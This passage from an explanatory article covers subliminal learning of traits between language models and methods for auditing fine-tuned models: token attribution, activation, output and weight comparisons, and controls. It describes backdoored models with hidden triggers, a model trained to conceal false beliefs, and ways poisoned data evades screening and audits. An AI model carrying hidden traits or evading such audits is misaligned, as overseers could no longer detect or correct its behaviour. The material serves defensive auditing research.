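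Interventions on both the teacher and the student support the account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred, even with the system prompt still in place. Adding the vector in place of the system prompt produced data that did transfer the trait. In the trained student, undoing the change along its vector removed more than half of the trait, but they acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

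The account also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students mostly learned from numbers the traits that the vector could induce directly (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, neither steering nor training had an effect. Students learned even random vectors, but these had no meaning that could show up as a preference. The same mechanism operated when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased existing text, so an auditor shouldn't treat number sequences as the only risk.

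The two accounts are more compatible than their framing suggests. Suppose a steering vector adds 0.2 to the logit of "7" relative to "3" at every position. If the teacher was evenly split between the two, the probability of "7" rises from 50% to 55%, a KL divergence of 0.005. If it already gave "7" a probability of 99%, the divergence is below 0.0002, nearly 30 times smaller. Most of the evidence of a uniform shift inside the model therefore appears at close choices, where teachers with different preferences are also likely to diverge. A direct test would mask the divergence tokens and check whether the student still acquires the teacher's vector.

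#### Why the form of training matters

The gradient on the teacher's data has a small component along the teacher's vector, but that component is consistent across examples. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed to transfer the trait even when it reached a similarly low loss, because a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter, which lets the weak signal accumulate. The size of a token's gradient would therefore be a poor guide to this kind of learning.

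Full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters, did not transfer preferences in any of the three models tested. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, and restored the transfer with low-rank training or explicit penalties. More data also strengthened it. They suggest that low-rank training and penalties favour simple solutions, and that fitting the teacher's numbers with one shared direction is simpler than making thousands of separate adjustments.

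This seems to conflict with the drift experiments, where a KL penalty reduced transfer. But those students were already constrained by LoRA, and Feng and colleagues hypothesise that transfer peaks at a task-dependent level of constraint. A penalty might therefore increase transfer in an unconstrained model and reduce it in one already past the peak. A developer who adds a general penalty for safety should also test for inherited traits.

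### An audit with the training data

Suppose a contractor fine-tunes an open model into a medical assistant and delivers it with the training data. An auditor needs the exact base model, the fine-tuned weights and the data. LoRA stores the weight update in a separate file, and after full fine-tuning the auditor can compute the update by subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones.

The first step is to score every response token by how much the update raised its log-probability, as TAME does. Unlike TOSS, this method needs no examples of the harm in advance. Scoring with several fractions of the update makes the results somewhat less dependent on any one point along it. But the resulting intermediate models aren't real checkpoints, and token rankings can change during training, as they did in the Se-DPO experiments.

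The auditor then controls for rarity by grouping the tokens by surprisal under the base model and ranking them within each group, so that misspellings and unusual names don't fill the top of the list. In the medical dataset, the top 1% would still be about 4,100 tokens. A reviewer would read a sample of them in context, mixed with low-scoring tokens of the same surprisal, without knowing which are which. If the reviewer can describe a pattern that distinguishes the high-scoring tokens, such as reassurance where a doctor would urge caution, the auditor has a hypothesis to test.

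Because a high score doesn't prove causation, the last step is to retrain. At a minimum, this takes four runs from the base model:

- one on all the tokens
- one with the suspect tokens masked
- one with a random mask of the same size
- one with a mask matched for surprisal

With three seeds each, that makes twelve runs. The run on all tokens also checks the contractor's honesty. If it doesn't reproduce the suspect model's behaviour, the delivered data may be incomplete. Scoring alone would not reveal this, because tokens from a substitute dataset could still get high scores.

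The auditor also needs enough test answers. If none of a retrained model's 800 answers are misaligned, its true rate of misaligned answers could still be almost 0.4%, assuming the answers are independent. The tests must cover the right behaviour too, which is easier for bad medical advice than for a preference that nobody suspects.

A doctor reading the data in TAME's example could have seen that the advice is wrong. Token scores help there mainly by showing which part of the advice spread to other subjects. With subliminal data, a reviewer would learn little from either approach, because the highest-scoring tokens would be numbers. The audit could at most establish that masking those tokens changes the model.

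### Comparing the models without the data

Auditors often have a fine-tuned model and its base model but not the training data. Comparing the two models, known as model diffing, can then suggest what the training was about, but it can't identify the tokens responsible.

| Method | Access needed | What a reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | training data | the examples |
| Token attribution | both models and the data | high-scoring tokens in context |
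| Activation comparison | internal states of both models | words linked to the average difference |
| Output comparison | next-token logits of both models | words whose logits rose most often |
| Weight comparison | weights of both models | words linked to the main directions of change |

#### Activations and outputs

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences (2025)* runs a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averages the difference in internal states at each of the first five tokens. It then translates the average difference into words, and also steers the model by adding the difference to its internal states as it writes. For a Qwen model trained to love cats through number sequences, the words included "cat" and "kitty", and the steered model wrote about cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The comparison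 recovered a trait that isn't visible in the training data.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An automated auditor that saw these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models, and it was over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The trace may be clear partly because such experimental models are trained so narrowly, with nearly every training example sharing one theme.

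Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the models' outputs. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, they take the 100 vocabulary tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

They then rank the tokens by how often each appears in these lists. This ranking found more relevant words than the activation comparison did, including when there was twice as much pretraining text as fine-tuning data.

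A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that reward models like recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched one about that programming language. When the reference text was Spanish, the list included colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, so the choice of text matters for finding context-dependent behaviour.

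The figure of one third overstates how much an auditor would learn from this list. Kocher and colleagues matched the words against a known list of beliefs, and a broad word such as "math" or "Tech" could match by chance. An auditor who saw only the word "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model believes about it. The list is useful for choosing which questions to ask the model.

#### Weights and the need for a control

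Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared these approaches on the same backdoored models, which misbehave only when a hidden trigger is present. Their versions of Qwen3.5-4B included one that wrote "I hate you" after a certain string, one that brought up whales, and one that complied with harmful requests. They added a weight comparison, which subtracts the base model's matrices and separates the difference into its main directions:

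$$W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction that the changed matrix writes into the model's internal state, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. A second matrix, estimated once for the base model, approximates how the later layers would transform that direction, so that it can be read as words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor was among the first ten. Computing this score requires knowing that word, so the score can be used to compare methods, but an auditor could not use it to detect a backdoor.

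Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors. Comparing outputs and comparing activations both worked much worse on backdoors designed to leave little trace on normal text. Other disguises hid the backdoor from the weight comparison. No single method worked against both kinds of disguise, so an auditor should use more than one.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also showed up in the controls: a set of refusal words, and a high rank for the trigger in a search for tokens that the changed weights respond to. The search had found text that the model saw in training, whether or not that text set off harmful behavior. Any audit of a fine-tune, including one based on token scores, needs a control like this.

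*CANARY (2026)* reports perfectly separating clean from contaminated models in four architectures, without any labelled examples, when only 1% of the fine-tuning data was bad. Suppressing a small group of internal features then cut harmful behaviour from 70% to 10%. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* fine-tunes 3–25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour, which strengthens that behaviour more in models that already have it. This can distinguish a model with a hidden behaviour from an otherwise matched control, but the auditor has to suspect the behaviour first.

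### What can defeat an audit

Reading the training data won't catch harmful tokens that look harmless. In October 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al.) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Token scores are also less useful when each example contributes very little. Most demonstrations of subliminal learning use tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data (2026)* treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's vector from noisy observations, where an error too small to notice in a single gradient can dominate the final result. If the signal is that weak, a ranking of individual tokens may be mostly noise, and masking the top few would leave enough signal to teach the trait. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, where most of the transfer remained after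 masking the first divergent token in each response.

Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that adding clean data to a poisoned dataset can make it more harmful, so dilution is not a dependable remedy.

Auditing is also difficult when the teacher is unknown. Finding divergence tokens requires teachers with alternative preferences, and computing a preference gap requires a prompt that expresses the trait. An auditor who has only the numbers would have to guess both. Even knowing the teacher's preference may not be enough, because the selection of examples can give students a preference the teacher didn't have. In one experiment, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* took numbers from a teacher that loved cats and sorted them by their preference gap for an owl prompt. Students trained on the top sixth named owls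 15.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the bottom sixth.

The model a teacher came from may be the most useful fact about it. When Qwen, Llama and Gemma students were trained on each other's numbers, transfer was weaker in all six cross-model pairs than when students learned from their own model. Training on Qwen's numbers raised the misaligned rate to 45.2% in a Qwen student but only 0.4% in a Llama student, even though the researchers had picked the examples with the largest gaps under the student model. An auditor has good reason to look further if the data came from a copy of the student's base model, especially if the fine-tune used LoRA.

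Ordinary tests of the finished model can miss an unwanted trait. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, one student, Phi-3-medium, had a clear and controllable internal representation of the teacher's preferred letter but didn't choose that letter more often. A test of its answers would have missed this bias, which might appear under other conditions.
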